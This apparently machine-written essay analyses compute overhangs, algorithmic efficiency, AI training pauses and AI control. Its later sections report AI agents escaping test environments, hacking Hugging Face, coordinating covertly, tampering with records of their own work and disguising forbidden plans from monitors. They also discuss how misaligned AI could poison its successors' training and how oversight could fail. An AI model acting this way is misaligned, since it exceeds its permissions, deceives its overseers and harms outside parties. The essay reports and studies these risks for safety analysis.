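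He guesses that such an AI could run at human speed on a single gaming graphics card, and that a developer could train it from scratch on similar hardware. That would be a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks once it runs in parallel. If the training resembles a 20-year childhood at human speed on one card, finishing in two weeks would take about 520 cards, which a university could afford.

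Those 520 cards could then run only about 520 copies. With language models, the chips used for training are the spare capacity. In Byrnes's scenario, nearly all the spare capacity would instead be in other people's data centres and home computers. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI once the method is known, so governments would gain little from monitoring the largest data centres.

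Byrnes thinks the jump would also be quick. In his view, getting from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years, whereas *AI 2027* imagines millions of person-years. He reasons that language models become useful early by imitating human writing, while a brain-like AI would have to build up its abilities from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that level took little extra work. Language models would outperform the brain-like AI for most of its development, so few people would notice it. The jump wouldn't need recursive self-improvement, which in his view would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

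Several of these steps are guesses. Byrnes says he won't argue for his belief that language models can never become superintelligent, and that belief looks less well supported than it did in 2025. He expected them to remain research tools in the same category as Google, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. But a better method could exist even if he is wrong, because language models could keep improving and still be much less efficient than a brain.

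The hardware estimate is also uncertain. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's operations are highly sparse and that graphics chips run such circuits very differently, so the same number of operations may not accomplish the same amount. Byrnes has also raised his estimate of how much an adult brain stores from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100, after a reader mentioned a man said to have memorised 9,000 books. The graphics card he had in mind can read 10 gigabytes from its memory 100 times per second, but it could read 100 gigabytes only 10 times per second and doesn't have room to hold that much. Byrnes still stands by his overall estimate. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, told him that training would take about 1,000 such cards because of memory. That would barely change the scenario, since 1,000 cards is still a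 small fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.

### Why heavy investment might prevent a jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2018 that progress will probably be more continuous. When many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody usually finds a slightly worse version first. A method that could turn existing chips into superintelligence would therefore follow methods that were nearly as good, which companies would already be using to make money. The world would change a great deal before the most dangerous systems arrived.

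Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his gradual path would be far faster than anything in economic history. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

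Heavy investment supports his view because it gives companies a reason to remove waste. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute saves about $1 billion if an engineer makes its software 10% more efficient, so easy savings of that size are unlikely to go unnoticed for long. In his 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes, who warns that he is no expert on language models, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Optimizing software for particular chips also brings only limited gains. If this is right, present methods contain little waste that a single discovery could suddenly remove.

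Byrnes agrees that developers quickly use up the easy gains within any one approach, but he concludes that this makes a jump more likely when somebody discovers a new approach. Researchers should reach the new approach's limits quickly too, especially if experiments need only a few graphics cards. Using up the easy gains quickly makes a jump less likely only while the approach stays the same.

Much then depends on how good the new approach is when people first use it. Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff needs some obstacle that lets the method become impressive but keeps it from becoming superintelligent for hundreds more person-years of work, and he can't think of one. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of research. The commenter added that the brain looks far more complicated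 than a language model.

The same commenter suggested that developers could combine the new method with imitation of human writing or with existing language models. An early brain-like component might then make a commercial model slightly better, attract investment and improve in public view. This is the more convincing reply, because companies that have spent billions on language models have a strong reason to try it. The reply depends on the two methods working well together, which nobody can test until someone finds the new method.

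Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, which people could have made long before they did, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases are weak evidence about AI because they never had thousands of highly paid engineers working on them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that has gone unsolved for generations despite a million-dollar prize, which shows that effort and rewards don't guarantee a discovery, even if the answer turns out to be short.

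A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* takes a position in between, expecting software alone to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before slow and expensive hardware changes become necessary. About 100-fold would arrive over 6 to 12 months, as people and AI together made a series of improvements, each smaller than 2x. If the whole 100-fold gain went into running more copies, the 580,000 copies would become 58 million within a year. That would be a huge change, but developers and governments would see several of the improvements before the last one.

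A large, sudden algorithmic jump within the current approach looks unlikely because so many people are already searching for ways to use less compute. A new approach could still cause one, and the record of language models provides little evidence about how likely that is.

### How scarce chips, memory and power are

In late 2026, companies are competing for AI hardware, and few useful chips are likely to be idle. Memory is especially scarce. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data quickly and uses the same manufacturing capacity as ordinary computer memory. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports a projection that AI data centres will take about 70% of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory, in 2026. Many manufacturers have already sold much of what they will make in 2027. The contract price of a common memory chip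 rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*.

The industry expects the shortage to last. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before late 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make about 90% of the world's DRAM, expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* adds that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Sellers benefit when customers fear a shortage, which is a reason for some caution about their forecasts, but prices have in fact risen.

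The evidence on electricity supply is weaker. *The AI infrastructure paradox*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a company's technology chief, reports that requests for grid connections in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, mostly because of data centres. Developers who fear losing their place apply early and ask for more than they need, so the queue exaggerates real demand. Still, the queue suggests that a company can't count on getting much more electricity at short notice.

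A shortage of chips shrinks the training overhang more than the running overhang. A company that wanted to make its largest run ten times bigger would have to take chips away from its customers or its own experiments, or outbid rivals for hardware that is often already promised to others. The chips that could run 580,000 copies already exist, but using them this way would be more expensive because the company would have to stop using them for something profitable.

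A chip shortage doesn't protect against an algorithmic overhang, because a better method works on busy chips as well as idle ones. High prices do encourage companies to look for savings early, which should make each remaining saving smaller. The shortage would hardly matter in Byrnes's scenario, because people already own many gaming cards, even though the cards now sell for far more than their official prices.

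The memory shortage could also turn into a surplus. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the risk of future overcapacity. Memory companies had a surplus as recently as 2023, when prices collapsed and SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won. Factories take years to build, and one new SK Hynix plant isn't due to open until 2030. If demand for AI falls before then, or more efficient models need less memory than manufacturers planned for, there could be far more unused hardware than there is now when a later software advance arrives.

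## Whether pausing AI development stores up a later jump

A ban on large training runs could also leave a lot of hardware available for later use. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains the concern with an imaginary policy that stops all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving in the meantime, so the first training run after the ban can use far more compute than the last one before it. Capability then climbs very quickly back to its old trend. Safety researchers would have less time to study the most capable models, and everybody else would have less time to get used to them, than if progress had been steady.

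Suppose the compute available for training grows 3x a year and developers pause training for two years. The first run after the pause can use nine times as much compute as the last one before it. If researchers also keep making training 3x more efficient each year, effective compute jumps 81x.

This assumes that developers catch up fully. They might instead restart with runs of the old size and grow at the old rate, in which case a two-year halt delays everything by two years. In *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts post, Zach Stein-Perlman treats these as two simplified models and thinks the truth is somewhere in between, though he doesn't know where. The table shows the largest training run so far in each case, counting the last run before the halt as 1.

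| Time since the halt began | No halt | Full catch-up | Old rate resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years, just after the halt ends | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 years | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 years | 81 | 81 | 9 |

### What the argument assumes

For a pause to store up a later jump, chipmakers would have to keep expanding while the law barred some of their best customers from their most demanding work. AI Impacts doubts that they would, because AI is one of the major markets for GPUs, the chips most developers use, and the only market for TPUs, a more specialised type. Chipmakers depend on AI very heavily in late 2026, when AI data centres are expected to take most of the world's DRAM. But people would still need chips to run existing models during a halt to training, and factories under construction and contracts already signed would keep supply growing for a while. A two-year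 halt would therefore probably slow the growth of compute without ending it. If growth fell from 3x to 2x a year, the first training run after the halt could use four times as much compute as the last one before it, instead of nine times as much.

A later jump also depends on research continuing during the pause. AI Impacts expects a ban to dispel the hype that new technologies depend on. Investors would quickly move their money elsewhere, and researchers would leave more slowly but also take longer to come back. Researchers who can't do large training runs might instead put more effort into better algorithms. Stein-Perlman thinks this unlikely, since companies were presumably already doing as much of that work as they could, and some improvements only become worthwhile at larger scale. His answer is about staff and money, but a cap on the largest runs would also free chips, which a company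 could use for smaller experiments or for AI agents that do research. If a shortage of compute is what limits algorithmic progress, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, the cap might speed it up.

A later jump also requires the limit to end suddenly. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, there is no jump. AI Impacts argues that governments find it much easier to pass regulations than to repeal them. The coalition that won a temporary ban will still exist when the ban is due to end, while the industry that opposes it will probably have less money and influence. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since got some of the rules relaxed, but they are still tighter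 than before the halt.

Stein-Perlman thinks a ceiling on training compute could plausibly end suddenly but is far from certain to. A government might let it expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or progress in a rival country might cause a panic like the one that followed Sputnik. Developers could also evade it by moving abroad or hiding their runs, though this would be much harder for runs above 10^26 operations than for runs above 10^20. AI Impacts' reasoning applies mainly to laws, because a company that halts its own training can start again whenever it likes.

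Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a ceiling, and suggests a new ceiling that rises gradually. In the example, a regulator could let the largest training run grow 9x a year after the halt instead of 3x, so developers would take two years to return to the old trend.

Even after the limit is lifted, developers may not be able to make good use of nine times as much compute. Stein-Perlman points out that a company would do better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. A pause would also interrupt the feedback loops through which better models bring in money, staff and data and help with research, though some of this would continue if companies could still sell their existing models. The jump would also take at least as long as the new training run.

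A partial catch-up seems more likely than a full one or none at all. The premises are most likely to all hold in a halt of a year or two that covers only training and has a fixed end date. A longer halt lets more compute accumulate if chip production holds up, but it gives investors, researchers and chipmakers more time to leave.

### Halting training, chips or research

Stein-Perlman calls a cap on training compute the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang. He thinks the objection clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas. If a government froze the number and quality of chips for two years, developers could make their first training run afterwards larger only by taking chips from other uses. If it stopped research into better methods but not chip production, the jump in the example would be 9x instead of 81x.

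If companies only stop releasing models but keep training them, developers go on learning how to build more powerful systems while the public has little chance to adapt. When the halt ends, people could face several generations of progress in a single release, even though development inside the companies continued at its usual pace.

A cap on training also does not limit how many copies of a model existing chips can run. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs but could run it on about 8, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. If the stock of equally good chips grew 3x a year during a two-year cap, it could run about 11,250 copies of the same model by the end. The commenter worried that an AI that escaped to other computers would find more of them to run on.

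### Altman's case for starting sooner

If delay lets chips pile up, it might be safer to build powerful AI early, while chips are scarce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in a February 2023 essay that LessWrong reproduced as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He compared early and late AGI, each with a slow or fast takeoff, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was safest. He thought an early start would make coordination easier and would make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

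Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* objects that Altman has also worked to increase the supply of chips. Its writer later commented on the LessWrong version that the article had aged well, because OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

Buying chips weakens Altman's argument more than improving algorithms does, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous once effective compute reaches 729 times today's level, and that chips and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3x a year.

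| Yearly growth | Time until the dangerous level | Chips at that point | Efficiency at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips 3x, efficiency 3x | 3 years | 27x | 27x |
| Chips 9x, efficiency 3x | 2 years | 81x | 9x |
| Chips 3x, efficiency 9x | 2 years | 9x | 81x |

Both kinds of acceleration bring the dangerous period a year nearer. With faster chip growth, the period begins with three times as many chips and less efficient software, which leaves more room for a sudden improvement. With faster algorithmic progress, it begins with a third as many chips. Altman's reasoning therefore gives some support to working on algorithms early, but doing so would leave a year less to prepare.

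A commenter on the article accuses its writer of misunderstanding "fast takeoff". The commenter prefers a usage in which a slow takeoff starts earlier and accelerates over a longer period, while a fast one comes later and is more sudden. Under that definition, heavy spending on chips now could be part of a slow takeoff, because it would speed up progress in the years before AGI and leave less for a jump at the end. This is close to Christiano's view, and it is a fair defence if companies use new chips as soon as they get them, but it doesn't address the complaint about lost preparation time.

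In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. He also expected them to need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. But by his own argument, the overhang would be largest if they slowed down late, unless the agreement also covered chips.

The period of scarce compute that his argument relied on is probably over. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, in its largest training run up to then. That is over four times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3. Even if the argument was sound in 2023, a developer can no longer act on it by starting early.

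### The search for precedents

If pauses tend to cause jumps, other technologies should show the same pattern. AI Impacts looked for it in several hundred graphs from two sources: the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track the cost and output of a technology over time, and a set of 21 case studies of technological progress. A clear example would show steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, would have to cause the pause, and improvements in an important input would have to drive the recovery. AI Impacts also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

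AI Impacts found no clear example of a pause in a technology's development leading to a later jump. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped abruptly in 1939 as the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the pre-war trend before progress stopped again. Few people had much money or prestige at stake in the record. AI Impacts suggests that if it had mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, making the growth smoother.

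The graph for optical cables fits the expected shape better, but the pause in progress had a technical cause. The next generation of cable needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier steps had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. No outside restriction held back either technology.

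The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved, so producers could have become much more efficient as soon as the ban ended. AI Impacts couldn't find usable figures on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one commenter accepts that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars. But the pattern didn't appear in other great powers' navies, and the size of a navy depends more on international tension than on technology.

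These results are a reason not to treat a jump as the default outcome, as AI Impacts concludes. It expects AI progress after a ban to resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ends at all. But the search is weaker evidence about AI than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most technologies never went through an externally imposed pause while their main input kept improving.

AI also differs from most of the technologies in the databases. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog suggested that many technologies develop no overhang because research into the technology itself is the bottleneck. For AI, the bottleneck might be compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record gives this some support. It is the only case where an important input clearly kept improving for other customers, and a partial catch-up followed. AI would most resemble this case if a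 government stopped training but let companies keep buying chips to run their existing models.

### Is a fast catch-up worse than no delay?

Even full catch-up wouldn't necessarily make a pause a mistake. In the first table, a training run of size 27 happens three years after the halt begins with full catch-up, the same as with no halt. If developers only resume their old rate, it happens after five years. So a pause brings a dangerous system forward only if progress overshoots its old trend, which didn't happen in any of the cases AI Impacts found. The possible harm from full catch-up is that people meet the dangerous system on the same date with less experience of slightly weaker ones.

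Stein-Perlman asks how much better two years of steady progress would be than two years of no progress followed by an instantaneous jump to the same level. He thinks rapid progress would be especially harmful just below the most dangerous capability levels, because safety researchers would then have the most useful models and the clearest idea of what they're facing. On this view, a pause could be worse than no pause if it ended in a jump across those levels, while a pause at the same point that ended gradually would give researchers more time when it is most valuable.

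The effect of a pause also depends on how people use the time. Some research has to wait for stronger models, but lawmakers can write rules and engineers can secure computer systems in the meantime. A cap also adds risk if it lets weaker companies catch up with the leaders. More companies could then reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and none would have enough of a lead to slow down and take precautions.

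### The pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it continued with smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August, though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

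Anthropic at first appeared to take a different position. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it held in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk simulated environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

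OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's internet filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of its other leading models resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI described as 11 days after the pause began. That count starts from the incident on 20 September, so the wider pause was probably shorter. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*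 (2026).

None of these halts lasted long enough to test the overhang argument. If available compute grows 3x a year, a two-week halt allows a training run about 4% larger afterward, and an 11-day halt allows one about 3% larger. Even a six-week halt would allow one about 13% larger. Estimates of AI progress are far too uncertain to show a rebound of that size.

The halts were also partial. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, says that both companies' August measures were much shorter and narrower than the pause campaigners want. Its writer also thinks that Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around that time, had finished training well before. Release dates are therefore weak evidence of what a halt to training did. METR found that some growth rates at Anthropic had recently risen further, but this can't establish the pause's effect either, because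 the acceleration had begun well before the pause.

The episodes provide a little evidence about the premises. OpenAI kept expanding its hardware. *Pacing our model development*, its newsletter about the August slowdown, also announces that the company had joined a data-centre project in Ohio of about 8 gigawatts. This fits the assumption that chips keep accumulating, although few investors would cancel a project of that size over a two-week pause. OpenAI described the large run it restarted as the one it had paused, and didn't say that it had made the run bigger to use the chips that had arrived since.

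OpenAI also used the September pause for work that didn't depend on a stronger model. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before training resumed. So even a very short delay can be useful, whatever happens to the pace of progress afterwards.

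Testing whether a pause leads to a later jump would require a pause of perhaps a year or more, during which chips continued to accumulate. The company that paused would also have to publish the size of the training run it had planned before the pause and the size of the first one it carried out afterwards.

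## Whether rapid efficiency gains make AI systems harder to control

OpenAI's engineers were able to fix the flaws their agents found in September 2026 because the company paused training for the repairs. Faster AI development leaves people less time for such fixes, and AI systems may also be doing more of the work that people would need to check.

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably stop it, correct it or limit what it does. This requires an alignment failure, meaning that the model pursues something its developers didn't intend. Speed alone isn't enough, because a model that does what its developers intend still does so when it runs faster. If there is an alignment failure, speed makes it larger and leaves less time to correct it.

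Suppose an AI agent oversteps its instructions in one task out of every 10,000. If a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, one of them oversteps about every ten days, and somebody can investigate each case. If a more efficient method lets the company run 1,000 times as many agents, there are about 100 cases a day. If the agents never overstepped, running more of them would add no cases, so any argument that efficiency threatens control depends on alignment being imperfect.

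### Less time to test

Suppose a thorough safety test takes three months. If AI progress is twice as fast as before, as METR estimates it is at Anthropic, those three months bring as much progress as six months used to. At ten times the earlier pace, they bring as much as thirty months used to, which is nearly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By the time the results arrive, the company may be using a newer, far more capable model that nobody has tested.

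This assumes that tests can't get faster and that the company won't wait for them. Automated tests could get faster, though a test that follows how a model behaves over weeks of work can't be shortened much. The company can always wait, but waiting puts it further behind when rivals are also moving quickly.

Testing required only before public release might come too late, because the most dangerous period could begin as soon as a company starts using a model internally. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release.

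Tests also miss serious problems at the current pace of development. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a faulty hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules. Adding such a test takes time, and the company has to know what to look for.

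Some defences would fall behind even if testing kept up. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each recipient. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both speed up, because most of the work on both sides is digital.

### Larger steps and fewer warnings

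If a company that releases a model every three months began to progress ten times as fast, each release would improve on the last by as much as thirty months of progress at the old pace. The company could instead release models ten times as often, which would keep each improvement the same size but leave only nine days between releases. In either case, people would have less experience with each level of capability before the next one arrived.

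Experience with weaker models matters because they may fail in milder ways first. The July attack on Hugging Face was serious, but people were able to investigate it and respond. California's government published recommendations for new laws about four months later. At ten times the earlier pace, AI would have made about forty months of progress in that time.

This argument assumes that milder failures come before severe ones. A model that behaves well only because it is too weak to gain anything by misbehaving gives no warning, however slowly AI develops. Slower progress helps with failures that show up early, but nobody knows what share of dangerous failures do.

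### Faults that successors inherit

An AI that helps build its successors could pass on its own aims. Chan and colleagues write that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones. An AI might, for instance, slip examples into the training data, alter the code that rewards the new model or hide a bad test result.

For this to work, the AI must have an aim that lasts from one task to the next and must want its successors to share it. It also needs enough access to their training to pass on the aim without being noticed. The new model must then keep the aim through the rest of its training. Developers themselves struggle to give models exactly the traits they want, and an AI trying to shape its successors would have the same difficulty.

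Companies have already begun to give AI the necessary access. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A similarly small number of bad examples might do real damage, though the experiment didn't test this. But a person could read all 2,400 examples in a working week, at a minute each.

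An AI could corrupt its successor at any pace of progress, but faster progress lets the corruption reach more systems before anybody notices. If people take a year to find it and each new model takes six months to build, it reaches two successors. If each model takes a month, it reaches twelve, and any of them might help to hide it. Developers could limit the damage by keeping an older model they trust and using it to check the new ones.

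### More work than people can review

Chan and colleagues estimate that AI could do about 20 million days of a researcher's work every day inside OpenAI, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate a day by 500,000, the approximate average that AI models produced on research tasks with a limit of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as current models.

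If a company had 5,000 employees who did nothing but check this work, each would have to check 4,000 researcher-days of it every day, or one every seven seconds. With the lowest estimate, they would have 72 seconds per researcher-day.

People could check samples of the work and have AI review the rest. Chen and colleagues did something like this in their main study, in which AI systems acting as researchers proposed 1,601 methods. These systems had to write a short paper about each method before seeing any results. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and could reject it, and another checked that the paper matched the code. This made the work much easier for people to follow. However, the AI researchers also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the code monitor may have shared their blind spots. Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem.

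A reviewer who checks agents one at a time can also miss what they do as a group. In a study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

Human review also slows the feedback loop. Burtsev notes that review can become a bottleneck as the amount of research grows, so less of each gain reaches the next system. A company that insisted on careful review would therefore be safer but slower. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" once AI can run whole research projects, and that companies will then try to remove people from the process. This prediction is based on companies' incentives, and a law or a company's own rules could keep people involved.

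### What the 2026 evidence shows

Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Supervisors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and they are more likely to miss a harmful plan if that reasoning becomes harder to follow.

The Hugging Face incident involved some of the problems of running many agents. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

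Neither case shows that fast efficiency gains caused the problems. Astra might be harder to oversee because of its training methods or its size, since OpenAI used more chips to train it than for any earlier model. The July attack required weak containment and agents that would exceed their instructions, and both could exist in a slowly developing field. To blame speed, researchers would need to show that similar models built more slowly, or with more time for testing, caused fewer problems, and nobody has made that comparison.

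Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the incidents involving its own models. One contributing fault, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in its production models over time, and it suspects this was because of changes to its training environments. Newer and more capable models are therefore not less aligned in every respect.

### Using AI to speed up safety research

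If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, faster progress needn't make AI harder to control. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models that help to build their successors could also help alignment research keep up. In that study, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, and Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

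The August study by Chen and colleagues is a broader test, covering ten known alignment failures such as deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. They then shared their results and tried again.

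The AI researchers tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one each method closed, then combined the results using a geometric mean so that the AI couldn't succeed by improving on only one test. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 43%, but if it closed none of the gap on the third, it would score zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

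For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a safety benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison when another AI questioned the model over several turns. These results make it less likely that the AI had only learned to pass particular tests.

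Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the participants.

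The comparison greatly favoured the AI. People submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the AI could learn from each result. The AI's score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't consider it a direct comparison. Still, each AI researcher cost only about $4 an hour (not counting the chips used for training), compared with $150 an hour for each person.

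The study's monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A misaligned AI might try much harder while doing the research meant to catch it.

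The study's most important limit is that every failure in it already had a good test. AI can't search for a fix this way if nobody has noticed the problem or knows how to measure it, as with the behaviour Anthropic's audits missed. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning.

Safety research may benefit less from AI than capability research does. Chen and colleagues point out that half-hour experiments let the AI try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, five AI researchers would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Capability research also has slow experiments, but its progress is often easier to measure.

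Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast. A fix that used to take six months would take about five weeks, but in that time capabilities would advance as much as they used to in a year. Safety research would fall further behind despite speeding up. The August study is good evidence that AI can help to correct known, measurable faults, but much weaker evidence that it can help with faults that first appear in more capable systems.

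### Human direction and understandable designs

People still direct AI research, including at Anthropic, where AI mostly assists the staff. Their oversight is a safeguard if they understand the work well enough to reject a bad proposal. Chan and colleagues worry that as AI takes over more of the research, people will lose that expertise and have fewer opportunities to spot problems.

Chen and colleagues found that AI systems doing research did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. People had still chosen the ten failures, the benchmarks and the rules against cheating. A company could take the result as a reason to stop asking people for ideas, but control depends more on people making those choices than on people proposing each experiment.

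An understandable design could make oversight easier by letting people look for a harmful aim directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. However, an explanation that is useful to an AI might still be far too long for a person. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that it would be a major milestone if people could no longer understand how a model worked at all. Efficiency gains from better understanding would help prevent this, while gains from automated trial and error might make it more likely.

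### How efficiency weakens rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as efficiency improves, a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute and stay below the threshold.

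If efficiency improves 6x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, in two years, which is well below the EU's threshold. The table shows how much this result depends on the rate.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the capability needs less than 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
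| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10x | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

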